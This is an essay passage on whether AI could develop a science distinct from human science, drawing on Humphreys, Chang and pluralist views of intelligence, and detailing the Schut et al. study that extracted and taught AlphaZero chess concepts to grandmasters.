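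In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) draw this idea as two overlapping circles, one for human concepts, knowledge and the abilities they make possible, and one for the machine's. Researchers who study trained networks mostly look for concepts that people already have, which lie in the overlap. Schut and colleagues are interested in the knowledge that only the machine has. Their example is move 37 in the second game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a very strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

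The drawing is a little too simple, because categories from two schemes can also partly overlap, as Ptolemy's and Copernicus's uses of "planet" did. A machine could likewise have a concept that matches one of ours in most cases but not all, and it would be easy to mistake that concept for ours.

### Hybrid and automated science

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) distinguishes a "hybrid scenario", in which people deal with science done at least partly by machines, from an "automated scenario", in which machines do all of it. Researchers in the hybrid scenario have to choose representations that suit both the computer and its users, while full automation removes the need to consider what people can follow. Humphreys found automated science more interesting but expected the hybrid kind in the near term.

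Coexistence is a mixture of the two. Machines would do a complete science of their own, as in the automated scenario, but people would continue theirs, and people and machines would exchange results.

Even hybrid science creates what Humphreys calls the "anthropocentric predicament", the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their abilities. A process is epistemically opaque to people if they don't know everything about it that matters for trusting its result. It is *essentially* opaque if human nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this. For example, someone who checked one step of a calculation every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years to check a billion steps, and a large simulation has far more.

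Reasoning that people can't follow is not entirely new, since science has always relied on some thinking that even the thinker can't explain. Quantum mechanics strained older ideas of what an explanation should look like, and human experts often can't say how they reach their judgments. A good doctor, for example, may sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to give a reason. Other doctors can learn to sense this by working on the same wards, but it is less clear that people could learn a machine's way of thinking by working alongside it.

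### Proposals for dividing the work

Several recent authors want people and machines to do different parts of science. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) borrow the biologist Stuart Kauffman's phrase "the adjacent possible" for ideas latent in existing knowledge. They think AI is superb at extending and recombining such ideas, and that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers consist of nothing more. People would decide which possibilities matter, create new conceptual frames, and take responsibility for the direction of research.

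Van Stan, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Is Biology Necessary to Advance Biology?*, similarly distinguish finding new mechanisms, which link variables biologists already have, from forming new kinds, which adds variables. "Trophic cascade" is one of their examples of a new kind. Ecologists could already say that wolves hunt elk and elk eat willows, but the term gave them a single thing to measure and look for elsewhere, namely how far removing a top predator changes everything below it. Van Stan and colleagues argue that AI can extend known mechanisms and even draft candidates for new kinds, but that only someone immersed in the living system can notice that the existing vocabulary is inadequate.

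In one case from Van Stan and colleagues, researchers sitting round a campfire looked at the paw prints of fishers, relatives of the marten, and had a hunch that the fine ridges were unique to each animal. They turned the hunch into a kind of fingerprinting, so that a record could identify the individual fisher as well as the species. The case illustrates how people find new variables, but it doesn't show that finding them requires a body, because a program that compared thousands of prints might have found the same pattern. Van Stan and colleagues concede that bodily intuition can mislead, and they repeatedly limit their claims to current systems.

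The philosophers Spelda and Stritecky almost reverse these roles in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* They start from Kyle Stanford's argument that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence just as well as the accepted one. If this failure comes partly from human habits of thought, a machine that works differently could help. They suggest using generative networks to produce possible phenomena that people wouldn't have imagined, so that scientists can test their theory against them. They aim to strengthen realism, since a theory deserves more trust once somebody has searched for alternatives by non-human means.

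All three proposals describe hybrid science. *The Legibility Problem*, by the computational biologist Carter, comes closer to describing coexistence. Carter expects communities of AI scientists to develop concepts "that do not map onto our own", and wants people to build a "translation layer" between the two sciences. Carter also cites the philosopher Brandon Boesch, who thinks that people will keep doing their own research in parallel, whatever machines achieve, because human curiosity cannot be eradicated.

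### One kind of intelligence or several

Whether someone expects human and machine science to stay distinct may depend on what they think intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views, with many researchers somewhere in between. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity, which animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment.

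A well-known realist definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores an agent in every possible environment and adds up the scores, giving each environment a weight. To see what a pluralist would object to, suppose that two navigators get these made-up scores:

| | Desert | Forest | Total, equal weights | Total, 80% weight on desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks its own distance and direction, like a desert ant | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
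| Steers by landmarks | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Which navigator is more intelligent depends on the weights. A realist needs a reason to prefer one set of weights, and a pluralist doubts that such a reason exists.

The "pluralism" in this paper includes the claim that different intelligences are incommensurable and that comparing them is impossible or meaningless. This is much closer to strong incommensurability than to Chang's pluralism. Chang thinks people can compare rival systems by what each achieves, as the table does one column at a time. A view about intelligence also doesn't settle whether human and machine science would stay distinct. An ant and a sailor use different methods to get home, but both have to reach the right place, and two very different minds might likewise arrive at the same theory of gases.

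### A separate science or a dialect

Language models learned science from human papers, and in experiments their research ideas have stayed close to familiar ones. So machine science may be only a variant of human science rather than a distinct one. Results in mathematics from 2026 also suggest this. AI systems proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, but they wrote the proofs in existing mathematical language, with existing definitions.

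AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked inside the network and found many strong correspondences with human chess concepts. This is a difficulty for pluralists. Unlike the systems that talk like us, AlphaZero did not learn from us, yet it rediscovered much of what we know about chess, as a convergentist would predict.

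The match is not complete, however. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers, which process the position later, did so with 50% to 65% accuracy. The deeper layers may have replaced the human concepts with others, or they may hold the same concepts in a form that the test can't detect.

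Chess is also an easy case for convergence. People invented the game, and its rules fix what counts as a piece, a move and a win. As Carter points out, a stronger chess engine can't change how the pieces move, but a stronger scientist might change a field's basic concepts.

Pluralists don't need human and machine science to have separate origins. Lavoisier and Priestley learned much the same chemistry, and French and Italian both began as dialects of Latin. Convergentists need independent inquirers for their evidence, but pluralists need only that the two sciences later diverge and both work. Kuhn thought specialties diverge when their members talk mainly to one another, and AI systems that mostly read each other's results could diverge from human science in the same way. Jimenez and colleagues, though, worry that systems trained on the same texts will converge on the same methods.

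### Whose aims a machine science would serve

A system of practice, in Chang's sense, needs aims. If all the aims of a machine science come from its users, it looks more like an instrument of human science than a second system. Krenn and Champion expect people to remain the "strategic leaders", deciding on the main directions and the resources, even when machines can explore without their help. Everything machines do would then be part of a human project.

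Suppose instead that machines had aims of their own. *More-than-human science*, an essay in the magazine Aeon, suggests that AI might pursue questions that human scientists have no motive to ask. The two sciences would then be distinct, but we would have less reason to expect the machine's results to be useful to us. The coexistence proposal therefore seems to need machines that share our aims, so that their results are useful to us, but also have different aims, so that their science stays distinct.

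A person or machine can serve someone else's overall aim and still have more specific aims of its own. A chemist at a paint company works for the company's profit, but has a chemist's aims when deciding what to measure next. AlphaZero's developers gave it the aim of winning or at least drawing, but each of its plans has more specific aims, such as gaining space on one side of the board. It learned for itself which of these to pursue and when, and Schut and colleagues suggest that this is one source of its unfamiliar style. Human players also try to exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time, whereas AlphaZero trained to find the best move.

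Krenn and Champion describe a more open-ended case, in which developers reward an agent for taking actions whose results it can't yet predict. This gives the agent a simple form of curiosity. Such agents learned to play many computer games without using the score. The developers chose the reward but not what the agents would explore. Similarly, people could set the final aims of a machine science while its working aims, and the concepts that suit them, differed from ours. How far they differed would depend partly on how much freedom its users allowed it.

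### If machines become better at everything

If machines achieve every scientific aim better than people do, scientists may have no more reason to keep human science than chemists had to keep the formula HO for water.

Carter recounts that in a 2005 chess tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers, because people and machines still had different strengths. After AlphaZero, a human partner added nothing. Philosophers have started to ask whether the same could happen to scientists. *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning* notes that the fear of displacement goes back at least to Marxist critics of the first industrial revolution.

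The most promising reply is that one aim of science is for people to understand the world. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle experiment and every chemical reaction. Scientists would be delighted with it but would still want to know why its predictions come true. A machine can't satisfy this wish by understanding things itself, because the scientists want to understand them too.

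Complete information would not be enough either. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that someone who computed the path of every molecule in a glass of water would have only a mountain of computer tape. To learn anything from it about temperature or turbulence, people would need those concepts and a way to find them in the data. A machine might not need them, or might do better with others. People's need for such concepts is a good reason to think human concepts would survive even if machines had no use for them.

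But people can understand discoveries they didn't make, as students do when they learn Newton's mechanics. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain machine discoveries, draw diagrams, set exercises and track what its pupils had understood. They also recall a short story by Ted Chiang in which human scientists have given up original research and spend their careers interpreting the work of "metahumans". Those scientists still aim to understand, but they do it by studying someone else's science. The argument from understanding is therefore a stronger case for human learning than for human research.

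Human research might continue anyway, for the reason Boesch gives. Chess players didn't stop when engines overtook them, and Carter writes that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any before them. Continued research would keep human science distinct, but to be useful to machines, people would have to contribute something machines lack, such as the new frames and kinds that Jimenez and Van Stan have in mind. Nobody has shown that machines can't learn to produce these, so it would be unwise to base a permanent division of labour on them.

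### Judging results without the concepts

If a machine science used concepts that people lack, people might not be able to tell whether it was succeeding. Oldenburg and colleagues raise the same problem about safety. If we can't measure a system in terms that make sense to us, it is hard to see how we could tell whether it will become dangerous.

However, people can often check a result without understanding it. Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, and it found more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than the ones physicists had planned. After half a year of analysis, they still didn't understand the overall idea behind the designs. But they could calculate each detector's sensitivity using tools that didn't depend on the program that had found it. Similarly, mathematicians can use a simple program to check every step of a machine's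 proof, even if no person could hold the whole proof in mind.

In both cases people could understand the claim, even though the method was strange. Physicists know what a detector's sensitivity is, and mathematicians can read the theorem. Suppose instead that a machine reports that a treatment lowers some quantity Q in the blood, where Q combines 4,000 measurements in a way that means nothing to any biologist. People could confirm that Q went down, but not that anyone was better off. For that, they would have to ask whether the patients lived longer, which puts the question back into human terms.

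So the two sciences would have to share at least the concepts in which people judge results. This is a modest requirement. Galison's trading zones show that scientists can agree on a measurement while disagreeing about the theory behind it, and Carter points out that a discovery has to become a therapy, a material or a policy before it is of any use. Carter goes on to say that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret, but one of Carter's own examples counts against this. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin, over more than 70 years, and nobody fully understands how it works. (Carter's answer is that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, which an AI discovery might not have.)

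Checking results works least well when failures are rare or delayed. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of including no such case. Someone who knew how the drug worked might suspect, for example, that it affects the liver, and look there. The network that predicted "rain pox" had also done well until its starting data changed. People could therefore rely on an alien science in conditions they had tested, but they would have little idea where it would begin to fail.

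### Learning what a model knows

People who don't want to let a trained model act on its own could still study what it has learned and use that knowledge to act themselves. How well this would work depends on how the model's concepts relate to ours.

If convergence is right, people could in principle translate everything true in a model into concepts they have or will eventually reach, and anything they could not translate would be error. If strong incommensurability is right, no translation is possible, and researchers who look inside the model will find only numbers they cannot interpret. Pluralists expect people to make partial translations for particular purposes, as Lavoisier's contemporaries could translate phlogiston into oxygen for metals but not for water.

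Schut and colleagues tried to make such a translation for AlphaZero. The program chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible lines of play. At each position, the activity in a layer of its network is a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers the researchers used. They looked for a list of weights, one for each number, so that multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results would give a higher score along the line AlphaZero chose than along the ones it rejected. Suppose the activity were only three numbers, (5, 2, 1) in the chosen line and (3, 2, 4) in a rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 5 and 3, so they pick out something that the chosen line has more of. For lines that AlphaZero chose to avoid something, the researchers reversed the comparison. They preferred weights that were mostly zero, and treated each list of weights as a candidate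 concept.

They then filtered the candidates in two ways. A concept had to be teachable, so they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A concept also had to be new, meaning the researchers could rebuild it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between human grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have passed both tests.

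Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
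| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which let White give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would have been losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards, and called one of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural".

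Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is fair given its size. If the teaching had done nothing, and each concept that changed was equally likely to go up or down, at least 8 of the 10 would still have gone up about one time in 18. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, to expect odd-looking moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. When they taught the early version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions for comparison, and it learned much less from those. A similar comparison with a second group of grandmasters, who studied random AlphaZero positions, would have been useful. The measure of novelty is also limited because it compares games, and players may know ideas that seldom appear in their games.

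If the improvement is real, it counts against strong incommensurability, since the players learned something from concepts that researchers had found inside a machine. Nobody defined the concepts for the players, and Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may not capture them fully. The players learned from example puzzles, much as Kuhn thought people have to learn the terms of an old science from examples.

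No one knows yet whether a complete dictionary is possible. A convergentist can argue that the ideas were new combinations of familiar ones, such as sacrifices and weak pawns, and that the players would have learned more with more time. The study can neither refute nor support this, because the researchers kept only concepts that a student could learn. Many of the rejected candidates were probably useless or relevant to only one position, but some may have been good concepts that nobody could teach, and the method can't count those.

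Partial translation of a model's knowledge is enough to add to human science, because each concept people learn is a gain even if they miss the others, but it isn't enough to certify the model as safe, because the untranslated part might include something dangerous. Using a model's knowledge instead of letting it act also means giving up some performance. After their lessons, four of the world's best chess players still missed AlphaZero's move about half the time, so letting AlphaZero play would have given a better chance of winning.

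Extracting knowledge from models also requires people who can understand it. Schut and colleagues worked with world champions because they suspected that only experts at the edge of human knowledge could absorb ideas from beyond it. Jimenez and colleagues worry that such expertise will fade if scientists leave the hard thinking to machines. A society that wanted to keep learning from its models would therefore have a practical reason to train people to do science without them.
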